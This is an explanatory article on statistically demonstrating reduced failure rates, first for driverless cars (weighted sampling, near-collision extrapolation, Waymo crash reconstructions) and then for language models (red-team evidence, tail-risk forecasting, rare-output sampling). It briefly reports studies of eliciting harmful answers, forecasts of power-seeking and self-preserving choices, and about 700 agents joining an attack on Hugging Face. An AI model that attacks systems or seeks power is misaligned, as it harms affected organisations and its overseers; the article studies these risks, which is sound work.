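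Feng and colleagues made the surrounding cars behave almost always as people do in recorded traffic. A neural network decided when one selected car should do something dangerous, and with what probability. Hardly anything in ordinary traffic has any bearing on a crash, which makes testing slow and also made the network difficult to train. The researchers therefore removed the uninformative time steps, which were more than 99% of the total, and trained the network on the rest.

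They compared how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Plain sampling | Weighted sampling | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
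| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The speed-ups are much smaller than the increase in crashes. On the two-lane highway, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic, but the testing was only 2,100 times faster. Because the weights were uneven, it took roughly 290 crashes to reach the precision that 30 crashes would give in natural traffic.

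Feng and colleagues checked the highway result against 234 million simulated runs of natural traffic, and the crash rates matched. But at the rate they measured, those runs would contain only about 37 crashes, so the check could miss a difference of up to about a third. The largest speed-ups have weaker support, because nobody could have driven a real car through 25 million tests for comparison. One variant of the training produced tests that underestimated the crash rate, so a badly chosen q can make a system look safer than it is.

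### Combining sampling with proof

A more recent idea is to prove that some inputs are safe and test only the others. Ray and Thakkar do this with a solver, a program that checks logical statements. Wherever the solver can prove that a whole region of inputs never leads to failure, their tool stops sampling there. The remaining region has a probability w under normal use, and the number of failure-free runs needed falls from 3 divided by the target rate to

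3w / (target rate)

For a target of one failure in a billion runs, proving that all but a thousandth of normal use is safe reduces the number of test runs needed from 3 billion to 3 million. Proving that all but a millionth is safe reduces it to 3,000.

On 126 small benchmark programs, the tool found the exact rate for 59, compared with 51 for program analysis alone. But plain sampling gave a narrower typical interval, because many of the programs had rates close to zero. The tool handles only simple arithmetic on whole numbers and requires the tester to know exactly how often each input occurs. It therefore can't be used on the neural network that drives a car, but a similar method could help with a conventionally written safety monitor.

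### Surrogate events

Near-collisions are far more common than collisions, and testers can count them both on the road and in simulation. An event used to infer the rate of something rarer and more severe is called a surrogate event. One common measure is the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how often something will go beyond what anyone has yet observed, such as a flood higher than any on record. For near-collisions, the analyst collects every case in which the time to collision fell below some threshold, say one second, and records how far below it went. If y is that amount, the theory suggests that the probability of exceeding y is approximately

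(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ describes the typical size of y and ξ describes how quickly large values become rare. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A collision corresponds to y = 1 second, because the time to collision has then fallen to zero.

Suppose a car has 1,000 near-collisions per million miles, and an analyst who has recorded 100 of them estimates σ as 0.15 seconds and ξ as 0. The formula gives each near-collision a probability of e^(−6.67), or 0.13%, of becoming a collision, so the estimated collision rate is about 1.3 per million miles. This estimate requires only 100,000 miles of driving, in which the car would probably have had no collisions.

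The estimate is very uncertain, though, because with 100 near-collisions the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. Even with σ adjusted to fit the same data, the collision rate is about 3.9 per million miles if ξ is 0.1 and about 0.09 if ξ is −0.1. These rates differ by a factor of more than 40, so 100 near-collisions would be far too few to establish a tenfold improvement.

#### When the ratio changes

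A simpler method is to assume that the ratio of mild to severe events stays the same after an improvement. The same assumption limits what we can infer about deaths from crash counts. There is often reason to doubt it, because developers fix some kinds of failure and not others.

Suppose an old release has near-collisions for two reasons. It follows other cars too closely, which rarely leads to a crash, and at night it sometimes detects pedestrians late, which often does. The new release keeps a better distance from other cars but is no better at detecting pedestrians.

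| Per million miles | Old release | New release | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions from following too closely (1 in 10,000 causes a serious crash) | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Near-collisions with pedestrians at night (1 in 100 causes a serious crash) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All near-collisions | 1,010 | 60 | 17 |
| Serious crashes | 0.200 | 0.105 | 1.9 |

An analyst who assumed a fixed ratio would report a 17-fold improvement in safety when serious crashes had fallen by less than half. Using a separate ratio for each kind of event would give the right answer here, but only because each ratio stayed the same.

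The ratio can also change in the other direction. In Waymo's human benchmark, about 6% of injury crashes are serious. Assuming the same ratio for Waymo's own cars would have made them look more dangerous than they were, because it implies about 10 serious crashes when they had 3.

### Reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler

Developers can simulate what their software would have done in past fatal crashes instead of estimating how often severe crashes happen. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) did this in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* for Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo already ran a driverless service. They found 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017, and kept 72 after excluding those that did not suit the simulation, such as crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour.

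An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports and other records, without knowing who would use the results or why. Scanlon and colleagues then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. The initiator was the driver whose unexpected action started the crash, and the responder was the other driver. They timed each simulation so that the two vehicles would collide if neither took evasive action. Otherwise the software might have avoided a crash just by arriving a few seconds later than the human driver.

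| Role given to Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged cases another vehicle hit the car from behind, which the software could do little about. The four less severe crashes involved drivers turning left across the car's path. In one, the software reduced the impact speed from 51 to 29 miles per hour and the estimated risk of serious injury from 29% to 12%.

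The responder results are more informative because the software had to deal with someone else's dangerous driving. Some assumptions also made its task harder, since the other driver never tried to avoid the collision. Others probably made it easier, because the simulated sensors performed at their average level, all the roads with recorded conditions were dry, and most of the surrounding traffic was missing.

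The initiator results mainly show that the software doesn't run red lights or drift out of its lane as these human drivers did. Even for these errors, 52 successes in 52 simulations can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 18. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test crashes the software itself might cause.

This omission limits what the study can show about the death rate. Suppose the software would prevent 90% of the fatal crashes that human drivers have. Deaths would be ten times rarer only if it caused no new kinds of fatal crash. If it caused new kinds at a tenth of the human rate of fatal crashes, the improvement factor would be 5. The reconstruction provides some evidence about the share of crashes the software would prevent, but none about the rate at which it would cause new kinds.

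### Comparing one release with another

Simulation makes releases easier to compare because the tester can run both through exactly the same scenarios. Scenarios in which both crash, or neither does, don't affect the comparison. If the old release crashes in 52 scenarios and the new one crashes in 40 of those and no others, the result is effectively 12 failures to 0, which is strong evidence of improvement. On the road, 52 crashes against 40 over equal distances would not be a statistically significant difference.

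This advantage depends on how the tester chose the scenarios. Developers naturally collect the situations in which the old release failed and check whether the new one handles them. Suppose the old release fails in 100 of every million ordinary situations. The new release handles 90 of these but fails in 40 others that the old one handled. On the collected failures, the new release looks ten times better, but the overall failure rate has only halved, from 100 per million to 50.

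A test set made of old failures can show an improvement when nothing has changed. The outcome of a driving test often depends on small random differences in timing or sensor noise. If each of these situations causes a failure only half the time, rerunning the old release on its own 100 failures will produce about 50. The tester has to rerun both releases to avoid counting this drop as progress. Even then, the test set omits failures that only the new release has.

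Scanlon and colleagues similarly warned that judging the software by the Chandler crashes alone could lead Waymo to fit its design too closely to those crashes. They said the company also uses thousands of other scenarios.

#### Importance sampling tuned to the old release

Importance sampling avoids this bias in principle, but it can still badly mislead a tester who has tuned it to the old release. In the cut-in example, suppose the new release crashes in only 1 in 1,000 cut-ins but has a new fault that causes a crash in 1 in 200,000 stretches of ordinary driving. The total crash rate falls from 10 per million stretches to 6, an improvement factor of 1.7.

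The tester runs the same 20,000 tests as before and sees about 10 crashes in cut-ins, which suggests a crash rate of 1 per million. The 10,000 ordinary tests have only a 5% chance of revealing the new fault, so the tester will usually report a tenfold improvement. If a crash does occur in an ordinary test, its large weight raises the estimate to about 101 per million, ten times the old release's rate. The method is right on average, but any single comparison is very likely to be far wrong.

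Limiting the weights doesn't solve this, because no weight in the example exceeds 2. The new fault lies where the tester had no reason to look. To show that such faults cause fewer than one crash per million stretches, the tester would need about 3 million ordinary runs without a crash. Weighted sampling greatly reduces the number of runs needed for known dangers, but for unknown ones it needs as many as plain sampling. In a fast simulator, 3 million runs may be practical.

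Some evidence suggests that a set of accelerated tests can work for more than one system. Feng and colleagues used their highway tests on a second driving model without retraining the neural network, and again estimated the crash rate accurately about 1,000 times faster than with plain sampling. But results from two models in one simulated setting can't show how often the approach would miss faults in a new release.

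### Errors in the simulator

More simulated runs reduce chance variation but do not correct for differences between the simulator and the real world. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a simulator accurate to within 2 percentage points, the car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios, a rate of 3.4%, while 50,000 simulated scenarios give a rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

After allowing for a possible simulator error of 2 percentage points, the range for the real rate is 0.7% to 5.0%. The 500 real scenarios alone give a range of about 1.8% to 5.0%, so the 50,000 simulated tests have not lowered the highest plausible rate, which is the figure that matters for safety. Zhao and colleagues add that two similar rates may come from very different failures.

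Comparisons between releases are sometimes less sensitive to this problem. If a simulator makes every release crash 30% too often, the improvement factor is unaffected. But the errors don't cancel if they differ between releases. For example, simulated pedestrians may be easier to detect than real ones, and a release trained partly on simulated images might improve much more in the simulator than on the road.

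A simulator can also leave out whole categories of failure. Feng and colleagues describe six layers of a driving environment but say their tests mainly covered two, the shape of the road and the movement of other vehicles. They left weather and other factors for later work.

The share of failures that a simulator leaves out limits the improvement it can demonstrate. Suppose that 10% of the old release's failures are of kinds the simulator can't produce. Even if the new release never failed in simulation, those failures could continue at the same rate, so the tester could not claim more than a tenfold improvement.

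Developers can estimate the share of failures the simulator misses by checking whether it reproduces real ones. If it reproduces all of 20 randomly chosen crashes from the old release, it could still miss as many as 14% of failures, which would limit the claimed improvement to about sevenfold. To claim a tenfold improvement, they would need it to reproduce 29 out of 29. This calculation assumes that the new release introduces no failures that the simulator would miss, an assumption that the old release's crashes can't test.

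## Estimating rare failures of language models

Testers of a language model don't need a simulator, because they can run the model itself as often as their budget allows, but they can't try everything its users will ask. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a research summary by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, contrasts thousands of test examples with billions of queries a day in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of finding no failures, but ten billion prompts in use would produce about a hundred.

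Counting failures in a test of this size reveals very little. Researchers have therefore tried measuring how close a model comes to failing, or deliberately making failures more common and then correcting for the increase.

### What counts as one trial

Developers can measure failures per response, per conversation or per task, and the failure rate depends heavily on which they choose. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 1 of every 10,000 responses, independently each time. If a conversation contains 20 responses, about 1 conversation in 500 includes a harmful answer. An agent, which carries out a task through a long series of actions, might produce 500 responses per task, so about 1 task in 20 would include one. A developer who measured an old model per task and a new one per response would therefore seem to have made failures nearly 500 times rarer, even if the two models were equally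 reliable.

Users receive individual responses, so the failure rate per response matters more to them than the rate per prompt, but published figures can leave it unknown. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported 4 failures on 328 test prompts, where a failure was an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If at least one response to each of the 4 failed prompts was harmful, the observed rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

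### What a clean red-team result proves

Many safety reports rely on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful answers out of a model. In the earlier example, 520 prompts produced no harmful answers. The chance of that result is 59% if the model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, as its predecessor did, and 77% if it fails half as often. A tester who started with even odds would therefore be only 56% confident that the rate had halved. Testing for a tenfold drop instead would raise the tester's confidence to 61%. On the question of halving, one harmful answer among the 520 would be slightly stronger evidence than zero harmful answers, and would make the tester about 61% confident that the rate had not halved.

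The same test is much more informative about common failures. If the old model failed on 1 prompt in 100, a tester who was 50% confident that the new model had half that failure rate would become 93% confident after seeing no failures in 520 prompts. But a model that failed half as often would get through 520 prompts without a failure only 7% of the time. The paper calculates that a tester comparing two models on 520 prompts each would detect this halving 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 3,679 prompts per model.

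Skilled red-teamers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an expert's whole campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the halving example. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure is very weak evidence that the model is safe. A tester can estimate the 90% by running the campaign on models known to be unsafe, but the paper notes that developers almost never report this figure.

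The campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the previous answers. Counting each prompt as a separate trial would greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence.

### Asking the same question thousands of times

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request many times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this with 313 harmful requests from a standard test set. They first recorded each model's response when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 ordinary responses to every request.

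| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single response | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after a single response but differ after many. The right-hand column may be somewhat too high, because even a very small error rate in the automated grader adds up over 10,000 responses. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

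### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces a bad output. Testers can measure this probability before any failure occurs. In a small test, two queries may both get only refusals even though one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer and the other has a 1 in a billion chance.

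Much of the risk in use comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will be among a larger number of queries. They convert each probability p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, which analysts also use for near-collisions, suggests that the highest scores follow roughly a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

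The method fits a line with coefficients a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to rarer queries. If each probability is written as a power of ten, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same fraction.

For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 queries is 1 in 1,000 (10^−3) and the tenth highest is 1 in 100,000 (10^−5). Along a line through these two points, the exponent is multiplied by 3/5 with each tenfold step up in rank.

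| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−5, or 0.001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−3, or 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−1.8, or 1.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^−1.08, or 8% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 10^−0.65, or 22% | Forecast |

The worst of a million queries is forecast to draw a harmful answer about one time in five, even though the test might not have produced any. The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the highest probability in the test had been 1 in 3,000, the last row would be 7% instead of 22%. Fitting the line to all ten scores makes it steadier, but ten is still a small sample.

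Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability is above some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when each query gets one response:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

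#### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments involved requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, which they could get from the model without repeated sampling.

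They compared their method, which fits a line to the highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They report the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts these into factors.

| Quantity | Typical error of the forecast | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
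| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 20-fold | 320-fold |

The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. If the 72% figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The method did better in a smaller experiment closer to real use. Researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The typical error in worst-query risk was about 1.5-fold, probably because the highest probabilities were already large, which leaves less room for error. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

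The researchers also tested whether a model given different instructions by different businesses would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts are most useful when no instruction in the test has pushed the probability above 50%, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively.

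These results are good enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear in use, but showing a tenfold improvement is harder. If the forecasts of behaviour frequency for the old and new models were each typically wrong by a factor of 6, and their errors were unrelated, the estimated improvement would typically be wrong by a factor of about 12. Similar errors in both forecasts would partly cancel, but the experiments did not compare successive models.

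The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, but they acknowledged that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

### Why the forecasts are too high or too low

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors come from. An earlier version of the paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

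One error usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that 1 query in 1,001 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but the average, taken on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 1,780. For the tenth-highest score, the method assumes 1 in 100, close to the average of 1 in 105. The top ten scores therefore typically cover a 17-fold range of rarity, but the method assumes a tenfold range. This makes the scores appear to rise faster with rarity than they do, so the extended line ends up too high.

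Overestimating risk is usually safer than underestimating it. A different assumption about how rare each score is would remove the bias toward overestimation, but the estimates would still vary randomly because there are only a few high scores.

The other errors depend on the model. If its highest scores level off, a straight line overpredicts, and if they climb faster and faster, it underpredicts. The most serious underprediction happens when a rare but dangerous kind of query is absent from the test. If 1 query in 50,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none, but a million queries in deployment would include about 20. The scores for ordinary queries may provide no information about the dangerous ones, and then no method of extrapolation can help.

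Forecasts can also be too low for real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of worst-query risk had been too low only 34% of the time. But they had used a single instruction to generate all their queries about each substance, so the queries were probably more alike than real ones.

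A test that misses one kind of query is especially misleading when used to compare releases. Suppose a developer trains a new model to refuse all the common kinds of attack but not a rare kind that the test misses. Every test score and the forecast may fall, even though the worst failures remain just as frequent in use. Similarly, a change to a driving system can reduce near-collisions without reducing serious crashes, so the ratio between them can't be assumed to stay fixed.

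### Training a model to fail predictably

To make forecasts more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They randomly divide a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that represents deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, measure the squared error, and adjust the model to reduce it. They repeat this with new random divisions.

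The first experiment tested this on a small language model that had to keep a password secret. A few unusually effective attack prompts made up 0.32% of the inputs, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error nearly 8 times smaller. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecasts each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, a simulated agent had to avoid traps, and the factor was 14, about the same as from simply training the agent to perform better.

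A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In a version of the experiment that did not prevent this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main experiments therefore blocked adjustments that would raise a score. In those experiments, the highest probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with ordinary safety training.

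The improvement on real prompts, taken from WildChat, was smaller. In the first attempts, the model stopped giving sensible replies. A gentler form of training kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which makes the typical error a little over half as large as before.

The method needs examples of the rare kind of input during training, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on kinds included in the training. It can help with a known danger that small tests often miss, but they have not shown that it helps with an unknown one. Training on a risk score can also make that score less reliable, for instance if the model learns to reveal the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in more than 8,000 longer replies per model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

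### Making rare outputs more common

Importance sampling, which developers of driverless cars use in simulation, also works for language models. Testers can make unusual inputs more common, as Wu and Hilton (2024) did in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Testers can also keep the input fixed and make unusual outputs more common, as Angell and colleagues did, and as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) did in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*.

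| | System | Rare output | Effort | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Three very small models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers | One chosen token, at rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | 65,536 model runs | 4.3 billion random inputs |
| Angell and colleagues | Five chat models | A harmful answer to a given request | 1,000 responses per request | 10,000 ordinary responses per request |
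| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M, which writes children's stories | A story that is very hard to read | Just over 400 million tokens | 420 million tokens of ordinary output |

A token is a word or part of a word. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce Wu and Hilton's rare tokens in 65,536 runs.

#### Searching for failures or extrapolating from inside the model

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Activation extrapolation uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input, and doesn't require finding any input that produces the rare output.

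The main version of the method records the model's activations on n inputs and splits each record into two parts: the component along a direction that makes the rare token more likely, and the remainder. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial records. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate rates far below 1 in 65,536.

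Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to do best. The comparison is less precise at the lowest rates, because a token with a rate of 1 in a billion would appear only about 4 times in the 4.3 billion random inputs. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure, and developers may most need to know about failures of that kind.

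The extrapolation assumes that the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Suppose the rare output occurs only when both parts are unusually large, and each is that large for 1 input in 10,000. If they are independent, both are large for 1 input in 100 million. But if half of the inputs that make one part large also make the other large, the true rate is 1 in 20,000, which is 5,000 times higher. Engineers made a similar mistake when they assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

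#### Sampling from a less safe version

Angell and colleagues altered each model's activations to make a version that gives harmful answers more often. They sampled responses from that version and weighted each one by how much less (or more) likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. With 500 responses, the method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers.

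The check was weakest for the rarest failures. If a request had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, its 10,000 ordinary responses would contain only one on average, and the comparison left out requests whose responses contained none.

A developer could use this method to test whether a new model is ten times less likely than the old one to answer the same harmful requests. That would be useful evidence, but users phrase the same request in different ways. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A model could therefore improve tenfold on the original wordings without improving nearly as much in use.

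They then used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%. But they divided the requests at random, so most of the other 70% were probably close variants of requests they had already measured, which made the test easier than predicting for a new kind of request.

The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems. Angell and colleagues also tested only single questions, with models that do not reason at length before answering. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do not need a less safe version of the model. They sample only from the original model and regularly shift effort towards partly written responses that seem more likely to end in a failure, much like the splitting method for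 driving simulations. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks.

#### Rewriting a response step by step

Dorman and colleagues start from one response and repeatedly replace its ending, accepting or rejecting each change so that unusual responses gradually become more common. They then correct the results to reflect the model's normal behaviour. Using about as many tokens as ordinary sampling, they could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude lower.

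The most extreme estimates were still rough. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some changed by nearly 100%. They concluded that the estimates were probably of the right order of magnitude, which would not be enough to establish a tenfold improvement.

Their measure of reading difficulty also made the task easier because it rises gradually and can guide the search. A yes-or-no judgement of harm can't guide the search until a harmful response appears, so testers would need a continuous score that rises as the model gets closer to failing.

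Schwarzer and Niekum raise the more basic concern that deliberately producing many severe failures, as these methods do, may itself be dangerous. This matters little when the failures are offensive words, but it could matter when the model is an agent that can act on real computer systems.

### Comparing successive models from published counts

To tell whether a developer's latest model fails less often than the one before, outsiders need the number of failures and the number of trials for both models, not just the percentages. A fall from 1% to 0.1% could mean 10 failures and then 1, in 1,000 trials each, which supports a claim that failures have become at least 1.7 times rarer. It could also mean 1,000 failures and then 100, in 100,000 trials each, which supports a claim that they have become at least 8 times rarer.

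Developers rarely publish the numbers of failures and trials behind their reported failure rates. In a preliminary review of nine public safety documents, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* found only one harm rate with exact numbers for both. None of the documents gave enough information to work out how correlated the failures were. Without such counts, outsiders can't calculate how strong the evidence is for a reported fall in the failure rate.

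Claude 2 failed on 4 of 328 prompts. If a later model failed on none of them, the difference would not quite be statistically significant. If the later model's true failure rate were a tenth of Claude 2's, testing each model on about 750 prompts would give an 80% chance of showing any improvement, but showing at least a fivefold improvement would take nearly 10,000 prompts per model. For a failure that occurs on 1 prompt in 10,000 in the earlier model, the same tenfold reduction would take about 1.2 million prompts per model to show as at least fivefold. Developers can run automated tests of that size, so when evidence about such failures is missing, it is often because they chose not to run the tests or publish the results.

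### When many failures are one event

All these calculations assume that failures occur independently, but copies of the same model share its weaknesses and may influence one another when they work together. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, which discusses METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

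An incident like this may count as 700 failures when adding up the harm, but it is closer to one failure as evidence about the failure rate. Suppose the next model has no failures over the same exposure. If the 700 failures were independent, this would support a claim that failures had become at least 230 times rarer. But if they are counted as one event, the comparison is 1 against 0, which would happen half the time if nothing had improved.

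When one user finds a way around a model's safeguards and thousands of others copy it, the developer may record a large jump in failures with a single cause, then an equally large fall after fixing the flaw.

Statisticians allow for partial dependence by reducing the number of trials. If n trials come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group, the effective number is roughly

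n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

A correlation of 0 means that the trials are unrelated, and 1 means that they always have the same result. Red-team prompts often come in families written from the same template. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. For a single group of 1,200 agents with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is only about 2, and adding more agents would barely change it.

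A clean record is also much less informative when failures come in groups. Suppose agents fail on one task in a million on average, but always 700 at a time, so that an incident occurs about once in 700 million tasks. After 3 million tasks without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence. But these agents would complete 3 million tasks without a failure 99.6% of the time. To support the same bound, the developer would need about 2.1 billion tasks without an incident.

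## Whether the old and new failure counts are comparable

Whether they use road records, simulations or language-model tests, evaluators compare the old release's failure count with the new one's. People who rely on in-service records usually accept this comparison, but sceptics object that the two counts come from different times, places and users. Those differences can lower the count when the system hasn't changed, or raise it when the system has improved.

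### Changed operating conditions

Suppose a driving system fails once per million miles on easy streets and 5 times per million on hard ones. A new release halves both rates. The company then expands into the city centre, and hard streets rise from 20% of its miles to 80%.

| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles on hard streets | 20% | 80% |
| Failures per million miles, easy streets | 1 | 0.5 |
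| Failures per million miles, hard streets | 5 | 2.5 |
| Overall failures per million miles | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Overall, with the old mix of streets | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The overall rate rises by 17% although the system has become twice as safe on every street. To correct for this by reweighting, the analyst multiplies the new release's rate on each kind of street by that street's share of the old mileage and adds the results, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.9. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark in a similar way. A shift toward easier streets would make an unchanged system look safer. If the old release had moved from 80% hard streets to 20%, its overall rate would have fallen by 57%.

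The choice of mix usually affects the improvement factor, though not in this example, because both rates halved. If the new release were ten times safer on easy streets and no safer on hard ones, the factor would be 1.7 with the old mix and 1.04 with the new one. Anyone claiming a tenfold improvement therefore needs to state the mix of conditions it applies to.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Over 10 million miles, the new release would have about 20 failures on hard streets and only 1 on easy streets, but easy streets make up 80% of the old mix, so the corrected rate depends heavily on that single failure. Its standard error is about 46%, the same as for an unweighted rate based on about 5 failures, even though the release had 21.

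The analyst needs failure counts and exposure for each kind of street, and exposure is usually harder to get. American crash reports don't include mileage, so *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* derived it from totals Waymo had announced. The paper had to leave Miami out of its main data because there was no stable mileage figure for the city. A developer comparing its own releases has much better records, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that the operator with the fullest records also has an interest in the result.

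Reweighting can correct only for recorded conditions that both releases encountered. If a new language model can operate a web browser and the old one couldn't, the old model has no failure rate for browsing. The comparison then covers only what both models can do, and the developer has to judge browsing against a fixed threshold.

Conditions can change even while one release is in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with successive OpenAI models. The rate of the typical kind varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time, so changes in users can't explain all the variation. Still, a difference in failure rate between an old model's last weeks and a new model's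 first weeks may have little to do with the new model.

### Pooling releases or restarting the count

Suppose a fleet has 10 failures in 100 million miles, then gets a new release and has only 1 failure in the next 100 million. The cumulative rate is then 11 failures in 200 million miles, or 5.5 per 100 million, which is only 45% below the original rate, although the new release's own rate is 90% below it. If the cars continued to fail once per 100 million miles, they would have to drive another 700 million miles before the cumulative rate was 80% below the original.

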